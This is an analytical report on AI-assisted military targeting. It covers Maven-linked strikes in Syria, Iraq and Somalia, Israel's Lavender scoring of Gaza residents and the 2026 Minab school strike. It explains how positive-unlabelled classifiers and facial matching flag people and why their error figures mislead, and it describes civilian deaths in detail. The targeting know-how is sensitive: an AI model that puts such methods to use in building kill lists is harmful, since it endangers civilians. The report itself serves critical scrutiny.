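In late October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three farm workers were driving home from an olive press. Most American surveillance focused on the compound. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, drawing on Manson's book, that Maven detected a vehicle the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack.

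Helicopter fire killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat, a father of five, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they had bought coffee on the road and were having fun. The military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. After NPR investigated, the military opened a second review but never released the results.

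If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and an evaluation of the detector would count the box as a success. The fatal mistake was inferring that the vehicle's occupants were a threat, presumably because it was driving near the raid at night. The box could not have shown the commander that the men were on their way home from work.

The detection still mattered because the men might otherwise have driven past unnoticed, although a human observer might have spotted them a moment later. A more sensitive detector gives commanders more objects to judge, and when they have seconds to decide during a raid, they will misjudge some civilians among the extra objects. The same sensitivity can protect people when a commander has already identified a target and needs to know who else is nearby, as in the shepherd's case.

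### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, after a drone attack on a US base in Jordan had killed three people. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who, according to his family, was standing a few metres away. His brother Anmar identified the remains. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, named him as the civilian whose death the Pentagon had acknowledged.

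American officials gave a series of statements that are hard to reconcile:

- **February 2024.** Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision from Project Maven had helped to identify targets for the strikes.
- **Late 2024.** A civilian harm report found it "more likely than not" that the strike had caused two civilian deaths, according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*.
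- **January 2025.** The Air Force chief of staff signed a letter of condolence to al-Rawi's brother. It did not describe the circumstances of the strike.
- **Summer 2025.** A Pentagon review acknowledged one civilian casualty from the night's strikes.
- **2026.** A Central Command spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described.

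The two answers from 2026 can both be true only if "no indication" means that the investigators found no record of AI use, perhaps because they had not looked for one. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target. But Moore's general statement does not prove that Maven helped to select this particular car.

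It is also unclear whether anyone misidentified the target. Al-Rawi was near the car when it exploded, and the public record does not establish whose car it was. The crew may have hit the right target and killed a bystander, or they may have hit a civilian's car. Investigators would need to know what led the force to the car to determine which happened.

The Maven Smart System could make such an inquiry easier. Its supporters told Manson that it tags every piece of data, so a target's path through the system can be traced. If so, the command should be able to look up a strike from 2024, unless it did not keep the records or the spokesperson could not access them. In The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’*, Dorsey says that a state is responsible for knowing whether it used AI in a strike, and that commanders should be able to question the intelligence behind it. A commander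 who does not know which identifications came from software also cannot tell whether two apparently separate confirmations came from the same detector.

Al-Rawi's family received no compensation from the US military. The Iraqi Red Crescent offered 250,000 dinars, or about £141, towards repairs to their house.

### Somalia before and after December 2017

Barisha and the death of al-Rawi are single cases, but a count of many strikes might show whether Maven changed the overall risk to civilians. Somalia is the obvious place for such a count. The Maven team sent its first algorithms to an American base there in December 2017, partly because a failure would attract little attention. Manson writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high". American forces had been attacking al-Shabaab, an insurgent group linked to al-Qaeda, for more than a decade.

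Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before Maven arrived with those from the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarizes the investigation and gives the figures in the first three columns below. The deaths per strike and the ratios are calculated from those figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
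|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 |

Deaths rose threefold because there were 2.4 times as many strikes and 1.3 times as many deaths per strike. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 correspond to the increase in strikes and 19 to the increase in deaths per strike.

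The increase in strikes, from 64 to 153, is far too large to attribute to chance, but the increase in the rate is less certain. The rate rose from one in seven, or about nine strikes, to one in five, or about 31. If the true risk had stayed the same and the strikes were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide roughly one time in four.

The counts rest largely on local reports, and it can be difficult to establish who carried out a strike. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the group collecting reports changed in the middle of the "after" period. The same page estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions since 2007. Shabibi's comparison has a minimum of 104 civilian deaths in four years alone, which suggests that he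 counted a wider set of strikes or used revised records.

Official US figures are much lower. In early 2020 Africa Command, which runs US operations in Somalia, admitted to only two civilian casualties there in more than a decade, a woman and a child, according to The Intercept (2020). Part of the gap comes from a dispute about who counts as an insurgent. The Intercept (2019) described a case in which the command dismissed a report of civilian deaths by citing "circumstantial factors" and an association with al-Shabaab, without explaining either. The command also counted one of the dead as a terrorist, although it had apparently not linked that person to the group.

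Even perfect counts would not isolate Maven's effect. In March 2017, nine months before the software arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes. Shabibi also mentions that lower-ranking commanders gained the power to approve attacks and that the military began relying more on contractors. Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes and the deaths per strike.

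The looser rules could also have hidden an improvement. Suppose they alone would have raised deaths per strike by 60%. The actual rise was 32%, so Maven would have cut the rate by about 17%. If the rules would have raised it by only 10%, something else, possibly Maven, added another 20%. The data are consistent with both cases. Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence of AI reducing harm in Somalia is therefore correct, but the figures don't show that AI increased it either. Palantir told Shabibi's investigation that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the quoted reply includes no supporting data.

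It is also unclear how much anyone used Maven in the first months. The special operations analysts in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it, and Manson writes that it "may as well have been in a closet". The project then sent someone who understood their work to help, and the analysts gradually started using it again. They took it more seriously after it detected a person hiding in bushes during a live raid whom the human screeners had all missed. If the software was not in use for part of the "after" period, it cannot have influenced the strikes in those months.

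It would be better to start in March 2017 and compare the nine months that had the looser rules but not Maven with the months that followed. The best comparison would use a list of the strikes that relied on a Maven detection, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which ones did.

Maven now supports Africa Command's operations. By 3 December 2026, the command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia that year, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026). In 2025 it stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm, so outsiders now have less information about the harm its strikes cause.

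## Lavender: scoring the people of Gaza

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist group that governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel in which gunmen killed about 1,200 people and abducted about 240. In the war that followed, according to officers who took part, the Israeli army used a machine-learning system called Lavender to rate almost every resident of Gaza on how likely they were to be a fighter. The officers said a high score was often enough for the army to bomb a man's house, usually at night with his family inside. By contrast, no public document shows that a SKYNET score by itself ever led to a strike in Pakistan.

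### The officers' account

Most public knowledge of the system comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war. He does not name them and refers to several by letters.

In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed people at home only if they were senior commanders. An officer had to gather evidence that the person belonged to an armed wing, find his address and work out when he was there. After 7 October the army extended the practice to every member of the armed wings of Hamas and the smaller Palestinian Islamic Jihad. That meant tens of thousands of people, most of whom Israeli intelligence had never followed individually.

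Lavender identified people as potential targets, while a separate system, the Gospel, identified buildings. Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and rated nearly all of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Officers added the names of people with high ratings to tracking programs, one of which, "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when a person seemed to have entered the family home. The air force could then bomb the house if the expected number of civilian deaths was within the limit at the time.

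Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people, two described the limits on civilian deaths, and only one, a senior officer called B., gave the widely repeated figure of 20 seconds' review per name. The officers disagree about timing. E. said the mass bombing of junior members lasted only a week or two, but others said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war and later widened the lists. If E. is right, much of that bombing happened before the army relied on Lavender wholesale.

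*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully check the reports without access to the systems. Abraham has since interviewed more insiders. *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) introduces a documentary based on conversations with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, meaning harm to people and things other than the target.

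### The military's answer

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told The Guardian, with which +972 had shared the findings, that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It called Lavender "simply a database" that cross-references intelligence sources to keep information on members of armed groups up to date, and said it was not a list of people the army may attack. Under IDF directives, an analyst must independently examine each proposed target and verify that it meets the legal definition.

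The IDF also says in its statement that commanders assess each strike individually, weighing the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and do not approve strikes by category. It says that the clear majority of its munitions are precision-guided, and that aircraft computers calculate the release point for the others. It accuses Hamas of putting fighters and weapons in homes, schools and hospitals, and rejects any suggestion that it had a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. The six officers partly agreed about Hamas, telling Abraham that its tunnels ran under hospitals and schools and that its fighters travelled in ambulances.

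Defenders of the military argue that AI makes attacks more accurate. In The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*, Matías Rott, a cyber-intelligence specialist, describes how software can model a target's surroundings so that planners can choose a weapon and a direction of attack that spare the building next door. This might reduce harm to neighbours, but it does not help establish who the target is.

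The best argument for using the software for identification comes from B., one of Abraham's own sources, who said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". A grieving analyst may well judge badly, but nobody has published an error rate for the older manual process, so nobody can say whether Lavender made more or fewer mistakes per name than people did.

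Much of the contradiction disappears if the IDF is describing its rules and the officers are describing what they did. Grobman (2026), in *NAZA's allegation of a system*, defends the army by arguing that intelligence and damage estimates were inputs to decisions, not decisions themselves. But an input can determine the decision if nobody checks it. The IDF's denial that any AI system identifies operatives is harder to accept, because an Israeli colonel had publicly described such a system months before the war.

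### Learning from known members

The officer, introduced as Colonel Yoav, headed the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. At a Tel Aviv University conference in 2023, he said the unit had used AI to find commanders of Hamas missile and anti-tank squads during the ten-day war of May 2021. The Jerusalem Post quoted him as saying that digital methods had "helped produce 200 new target assets", and that such work had at times taken almost a year. His description closely matches what Abraham's sources later said about Lavender.

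The colonel named the technique, positive-unlabelled learning. An ordinary classifier needs examples of both insurgents and civilians, but intelligence agencies seldom confirm that anyone is a civilian. Positive-unlabelled learning works without those examples:

1. Analysts list the people they believe to be members. These are the positives.
2. They leave everyone else unlabelled, because some of the others are members whom nobody has found yet.
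3. The program works out each person's contacts and other features.
4. It ranks the unlabelled people by how much they resemble the known members.
5. Officers choose a threshold and treat the people above it as suspects.

A program can easily learn to estimate the probability that someone with given features is on the list of known members. To turn this into the probability that the person is a member at all, the standard method divides by *c*, the share of all members who are on the list:

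P(member | features) = P(on the list | features) / c

The formula is correct only if the known members are a random sample of all members. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 100 are fighters and analysts know 20 of them, so *c* is 0.2. All 20 are rocket commanders, who change phones often. Only 8 of the other 80 fighters do so, along with 45 of the 900 civilians. Of the 73 people who change phones often, 20 are known fighters, or 27%. Dividing that share by 0.2 gives 137%, an impossible probability, and software that capped it at 100% would treat all 73 as certain fighters. Only 28 of them are fighters, or 38%, and 45 of the 53 new suspects are civilians. The program also misses the 72 fighters who don't change phones often.

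If the known 20 had been a random sample, five or six of them would have changed phones often, and the formula would have come close to the right answer. Israel probably did not have one. B. said the army did not routinely track junior members before the war, so the people it knew best were presumably more senior than those it wanted to find.

The list can also be too broad. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil defence workers in the training data. Such workers might phone each other after every explosion and take calls from strangers at night. A program trained on them would treat those habits as signs of membership and give high ratings to medics and ambulance drivers. Officers reported that Lavender flagged police, civil defence workers and fighters' relatives. A test against the same list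 would count a flagged civil defence worker as a correct identification.

War also made some of the features less useful for identifying militants. In a 2021 book on how to build a "target machine", written under a pen name, the commander of Unit 8200 gave examples of suspicious features: sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, replacing a phone every few months and moving house frequently. Within weeks of the first strikes, bombing and evacuation had displaced most of Gaza's people, and one officer noted that "in war, Palestinians change phones all the time". Habits that had distinguished a minority in peacetime were now common. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that Lavender and three other Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

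### What "90% accuracy" measured

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found the program 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then let officers act on the lists without asking why the program had chosen someone or looking at the underlying intelligence.

The staff sampled only people Lavender had flagged, so their figure resembles precision and does not measure how many fighters Lavender missed. If the figure held for all 37,000 names, 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

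Those 3,700 would be about 0.16% of Gaza's civilians, close to the false positive rate of an early version of SKYNET. Lavender's precision could still be far higher than SKYNET's, because fighters were much more common in Gaza than couriers were in Pakistan. One in ten people on Lavender's list was there by mistake, although this was unlikely to happen to an ordinary Gazan.

The true precision could have been lower. The sample was only a few hundred people. If it was 300, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 86% to 93%, which corresponds to between 2,600 and 5,200 mistaken names. The public accounts also do not establish what evidence the checkers used to determine each person's real status. If they used the same phone records as the program, they would have tended to make the same mistakes.

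The sample also measured affiliation, which is broader than a combat role. Hamas ran ministries, police and rescue services as well as an armed wing. One officer called the boundary vague and asked whether a man who did the group favours, or one who had left it, counted. B. described the remaining 10% as people outside the armed wing, but Abraham's account of the sample refers to affiliation with Hamas in general. If a quarter of the 33,300 correctly listed people did no fighting, only about 25,000 of the 37,000, or 67%, would be people a force may attack at any time under the Red Cross test.

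The army's standard is looser than the Red Cross's but still excludes civil servants. Under the IDF statement, membership of an organised armed group, "like the Hamas' military wing", is enough to make someone a lawful target, whatever their role. A cook on the armed wing's payroll might therefore be a lawful target, but a rescue worker employed by a Hamas-run ministry would not.

### Lower thresholds and longer lists

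The 90% figure describes the list the staff sampled, and that list kept changing. B. said that on days without enough highly rated people, "we attacked at a lower threshold", while superiors shouted for more targets. He also said that the number peaked at 37,000 and depended on "where you set the bar" for a Hamas operative. When the army defined the term more broadly, Lavender flagged more police and civil defence workers.

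The demand for more targets came from as high as the prime minister. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. When told that the air force had hit 1,500 targets, Benjamin Netanyahu asked, "Why not 5,000 targets?" By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. These included buildings and other targets unrelated to Lavender.

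Lower-rated people are less likely to be fighters, so adding them reduces the precision of the whole list. The figures in this example are invented, except for the total of 37,000:

| | People | Fighters | Civilians | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold, as sampled | 15,000 | 13,500 | 1,500 | 90% |
| Added by a lower threshold | 22,000 | 13,200 | 8,800 | 60% |
| Whole list | 37,000 | 26,700 | 10,300 | 72% |

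An officer who still believed the list was 90% accurate would expect 3,700 mistakes when there were 10,300. The staff took their sample before the threshold changed, so 3,700 is more likely to be too low than too high for the longest version of the list. The army could have checked by sampling again after each change, but none of the officers mentioned a new sample.

### Twenty seconds a name

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. At that pace, reviewing all 37,000 names would take one officer about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At ten minutes a name, the review would take about 6,200 hours, which 26 officers could have worked in a month. More careful checks would have slowed the bombing, but a large intelligence service could have done them. One officer who defended the practice said a junior fighter was not worth the time.

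In those 20 seconds B. checked that the target was a man, often by listening to his voice. The army assumed that the armed wings had no women, so a woman's voice meant that Lavender had made a mistake, but the check could not detect a wrongly flagged man. If women made up a quarter of the 3,700 people flagged by mistake, removing them would raise precision only from 90% to about 92%. B. said that he had "zero added value as a human" and merely approved Lavender's selections. His account fits automation bias, which researchers have also measured in experiments.

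Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, interviewed in *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026), conclude that Lavender violates humanitarian law. The duty to do everything feasible to verify each target is a more serious difficulty than the average error rate of 10%, because the law does not require certainty and that rate does not by itself make every strike unlawful. One officer described the protocol as acting on a name without being sure of it because "statistically it's fine". But a list that is 90% accurate on average can include both people who are almost certainly fighters and people who are as likely as not to be civilians. Reading the intelligence on a particular man might have shown which group he belonged to.

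### When a phone changes hands

Lavender rated people, but much of its evidence came from phones, and a phone can pass to someone else. A man who buys or inherits a fighter's old handset may also acquire part of its record of calls and contacts, and Lavender can then flag him because of what the previous owner did. Officers said this happened, and that Lavender also flagged people who had the same name and nickname as a fighter.

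A phone can also change hands after Lavender has correctly flagged its owner, and the tracking program then follows the new user home. According to B., fighters often gave their phones to a son, an older brother or "just a random man", and the army bombed that person in his house with his family. He said these cases made up most of the mistakes. Checking for a man's voice could reveal that a phone had passed to a wife, but not that it had passed to a brother.

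A sample that tested only whether the listed person belonged to Hamas would have missed this second kind of mistake, which is an error in tracking a correctly listed person. Suppose 90% of the names are correct, 90% of the phones are still with their owners, and 90% of those owners are at home when the bomb falls. If the three are independent, only 73% of strikes will reach an affiliate of Hamas.

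The army's information about where a man lived could also be out of date. Abraham reported several occasions on which the air force destroyed a house when the target was not inside, because officers had not checked in real time whether he was there. Abraham and Szor write that this happened in "many cases".

### Mistaken targets and accepted deaths

Most of the civilians who died in these strikes were probably not on any list. They lived with someone who was, and the army had decided in advance how many of them it would accept killing. Their deaths raise the question of proportionality, while the death of a wrongly listed man is a failure of distinction. Better identification would prevent only some of the deaths:

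| What happens | Who dies | Would a perfect list of fighters prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender flags a police officer as a fighter | The officer and his household | Yes |
| A fighter gives his phone to his brother | The brother and his household | No |
| The fighter leaves before the bomb falls | His household | No |
| The fighter is at home and the army accepts the expected deaths | The fighter and his household | No |

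Two officers said that during the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior member that Lavender marked. B. said the limit fell to five after a week and later rose again. Several times the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a senior commander, and one source said it authorised about 300 in the strike of 17 October 2023 that killed Ayman Nofal, who led Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade. The general who was deputy commander for operations and intelligence in the American-led war against Islamic State said the limit in that war for a low-level commander was typically zero. The IDF denies that it assessed proportionality by category.

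A., another officer, gave the example of a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians. If Lavender made no mistakes, ten such strikes would kill 10 fighters and 100 civilians, making civilians 90.9% of the dead. If one of the ten targets were a civilian, the share would rise only to 91.8%. The choice to attack people at home therefore affected the civilian share of deaths far more than the reported 10% error did. But the mistaken strike would kill eleven civilians for no military gain, and, as at Bounti, the wrong label would make the proportionality assessment worthless.

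Gaza's health ministry counted about 15,000 dead in the first six weeks. If every one of them had died in a strike that killed eleven people, as in this example, there would have been fewer than 1,400 strikes, far below the 37,000 names on the list. The figure of 3,700 mistaken names is therefore an estimate of how many people the list exposed to attack by mistake, not how many the army killed.

Abraham and Szor go further and conclude that the purpose of the campaign was to kill civilians. The Jerusalem Post replies that an army estimates civilian deaths before a strike to limit them, and that the officers described limits that stopped some strikes. B. did say that when the limit was five, "if the whole family was home, we couldn't bomb it", which supports the newspaper's view that the calculation had some effect. His account also confirms that officers often knew families were inside. How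 much the calculation protected those families depended entirely on where the army set the limit.

Ben Daniel argues that "accuracy is not the same as restraint", because a system that makes each strike easier to justify also allows many more strikes. For example, an army that halves its error rate from 10% to 5% but attacks three times as many people will kill 50% more civilians by mistaken identity. It will also kill three times as many bystanders if the average household stays the same size.

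### The army's own list of dead fighters

In 2025 reporters from +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian obtained figures from a classified Israeli database that records which fighters the army believes it has killed. +972's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that the database listed 47,653 members of the two armed wings. By May 2025 the army considered 7,330 of them certainly dead and 1,570 probably dead, 8,900 in all. Gaza's health ministry had then counted about 53,000 deaths. If all 8,900 were among those deaths, 83% of the dead were civilians.

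The real share might be lower, because the database omits fighters whose bodies nobody identified by name and people who fought without belonging to either group. It might also be higher, because several studies suggest that the health ministry missed many deaths, possibly tens of thousands. The IDF at first did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later it asked to rephrase its reply and called them incorrect, without explaining why. Israeli officials had publicly claimed far more dead fighters, but even the highest estimate in the report, 23,000 in June 2025, would mean that more than half of the dead were civilians.

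Intelligence sources trusted the database more than those public claims because it links each death it treats as certain to a specific piece of intelligence. Earlier totals relied on commanders' reports, and an intelligence source who accompanied troops said that "people are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death." In one case, a battalion in Rafah listed as terrorists around 100 people it had killed, although an officer in the unit said that all but two had been unarmed.

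The 83% figure is the civilian share of deaths in Gaza, whereas Lavender's error rate is the share of its targets wrongly identified as fighters. An army that identified every target correctly but killed five bystanders with each fighter would have an error rate of zero, yet 83% of the people it killed would be civilians. The civilian share would be the same for an army that killed no bystanders but misidentified five of every six targets, an error rate of 83%. The Gaza total also includes people killed by shelling, ground troops and strikes on buildings, and Lavender may have played no part in those attacks.

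The army could still use the database to help measure Lavender's mistakes by comparing the two lists name by name. Sources said the 47,653 names came from internal Hamas and Islamic Jihad documents the army had acquired, which would make them largely independent of phone surveillance. The share of Lavender's 37,000 names that also appear in those documents would be a much better test than the manual sample of 2023. It would measure membership, not combat function, and some of the documents might be out of date. The reporters received only totals, so they could not make the comparison, and the IDF has not published one.

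### Faces, voices and intercepted Arabic

Reports since 2024 describe other Israeli systems that identify or locate people. The Israeli news site Ynet cited a New York Times report in which three Israeli intelligence officials confirmed the use of facial recognition in Gaza. Such software converts a face into numbers and measures how similar they are to the numbers for each face on a watch list. A match may identify a person, but it doesn't show whether that person should be on the list.

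The number of false matches grows with the size of the list. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different faces once in a million comparisons, and compares each passer-by with 37,000 photographs. An innocent person then has about a 3.6% chance of matching at least one of them. If 10,000 displaced civilians walked past the camera, the software would wrongly flag about 360. Soldiers at a checkpoint, unlike a pilot above a house, can at least question the person before deciding what to do.

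Ynet's *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages*, again drawing on The New York Times, describes how Israeli intelligence used AI to analyse audio and locate Ibrahim Biari, the commander of Hamas's Jabaliya Battalion, in late October 2023. The risks came from a possible error in his location and from the number of people around him. Because his role was already known, the case offers little evidence about software that decides who is a fighter.

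Unit 8200, from which Microsoft withdrew some services in 2025, has also trained a large language model on the Arabic material it has collected. StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* reports that the unit was building a chatbot to answer questions about people under surveillance and sped up the work after October 2023. StrategyPage gives no error rate, and its claim that these models revealed what everyone in the West Bank was doing is hard to believe.

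Testing a chatbot is harder than testing Lavender. Intelligence staff could sample the people Lavender scored above a threshold and count how many were members, but a chatbot produces sentences, and its accuracy may depend on how an officer words the question. It can misread slang or a joke, or give a fluent answer that the intercepts do not support. An officer might ask it about someone Lavender has flagged and take a damning answer as confirmation, even though both systems may have used the same phone calls.

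## The Minab school strike: an outdated label in a fast targeting system

On 28 February 2026, American missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The strike is the best documented recent case of a civilian object carrying a military label in a targeting process supported by AI. American forces planned strikes in Iran with the Maven Smart System, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. This was a war between states, and the error concerned a building, so it didn't involve telling insurgents from civilians. But forces that fight insurgents also keep lists of buildings, and those entries can go out of date in the same way.

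### How a school kept a military label

The building was originally inside a Revolutionary Guard navy base, so the military label was once correct. Satellite images in *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, a New York Times investigation by Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues, show that a fence was built between the building and the base between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers were removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. Reuters (2026) also found archived copies of the school's website.

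In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the military's target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes that database as a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry in the database.

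The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) therefore passed the site to Central Command, which ran the war, with a code that marked it as military. Officers there used the agency's data to create the coordinates. Intelligence officers should check old data against newer satellite imagery. Investigators have not publicly explained why nobody did so in this case. Barnes and colleagues point out that the DIA had long given Iran's navy a lower priority than its missiles.

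The school might have been identifiable without newer imagery. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the pictures in use were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. Brightly coloured walls and a football pitch were already visible in images from 2018, according to a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). If both reports are right, the old pictures probably showed signs that the building was a school, but no one had examined them with its current use in mind.

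Labels like this one can become wrong even if they were correct when analysts assigned them. Suppose that 1% of the military sites in a database turn civilian each year and nobody updates the entries. After ten years, 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, of the labels would be wrong, which is about 96 civilian sites on a list of 1,000 targets. Insurgent sites probably change faster, because a group can leave a rented house overnight and a family can move in the next week.

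### The strike and the count of the dead

The missiles hit between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m., during lessons, on the first day of the war. Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. It describes three impacts. After the first, the principal moved pupils into an interior prayer room and phoned parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room. But Erfan's (2026) newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, based on Bloomberg's investigation, reports two missiles. The missiles were Tomahawks, which only the United States is known to have used in this war.

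Most counts of the dead fall between 150 and about 180. In March, Reuters quoted Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva as saying that 150 students were killed. Other Iranian officials told Barnes and colleagues' newspaper that at least 175 people died, most of them children. Cohen's CNN investigation, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media reports of 182 dead, 168 of them children and 14 adults. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, also gave the figure 168 in OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026), but his count included pupils, teachers and other victims. One of the two 168 figures may be a garbled version of the other.

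Later counts are lower. A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that at least 156 people had died, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). Bloomberg's figure of at least 123 covers only children, so it does not contradict the UN's.

### Old data, bypassed warnings and trust in Maven

In March, officials told Barnes and colleagues that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. They thought this unlikely and suspected ordinary human error. The article compares the strike with the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three people. The CIA had used old maps and mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of an arms agency, and military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site.

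A week later, Albergotti (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, based on interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the base would have been a "deliberate" target, one that analysts had put on a list long before the war. They said software mostly helped find unknown or moving targets.

CNN's reporting in July shifted attention from the analysts to the commanders. Its sources said that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that these warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform and called for the intelligence to be verified again. According to Cohen, two of the sources said the commanders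 had acted for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war.

In September, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. Officials told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI had contributed to the strike. Some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blamed AI overstates the findings, in which AI was one of several causes.

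Palantir, which makes the system, replied that it was responsible neither for the underlying data nor for identifying gaps in the intelligence, 凤凰网 reports.

Most of these accounts are compatible. The wrong label came from people and an old database, as the officials said in March, and staff could have relied too much on Maven even if it worked properly. If they believed the software would flag stale entries, they would have assumed that an unflagged entry was current. But if nobody had built Maven to check the age of its data, an unflagged entry could still have been out of date. An article in Just Security similarly suggests that the software may have given an old mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence". A recommendation based on a database entry is not independent evidence that the entry is right.

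The reports from CNN and Bloomberg are harder to reconcile. CNN's sources described warnings that commanders ignored, whereas Bloomberg's described staff waiting for warnings from Maven. The alerts may have stayed in the target-development platform when the entry was passed to Maven. Or so many entries may have carried an age warning that officers stopped paying attention. The inquiry could settle this by tracing what each officer saw on screen. It could also establish whether Maven "recommended" the site by picking it from the existing target list, which would reconcile Bloomberg's report with Albergotti's.

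### An inquiry without a published report

The Pentagon had still not released its findings on 23 October, according to EconoTimes. The independent investigator submitted a first version in April, according to members of Congress. In May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Lawmakers were still demanding the findings in July, when President Trump told Fox News, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

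After a notable strike, analysts usually review all the satellite imagery and other intelligence in detail, but by early July the military had not ordered such a review for Minab. An American official told CNN that the independent inquiry replaced it. CNN's sources said the two could have run at the same time. They also said Central Command had restricted access to interviews that might have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes while the strikes continued.

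The UN mission published its own findings in September. It concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The mission found that American forces had aimed at the school building without properly checking what it was, which it called reckless and "beyond mere negligence". It rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had strayed.

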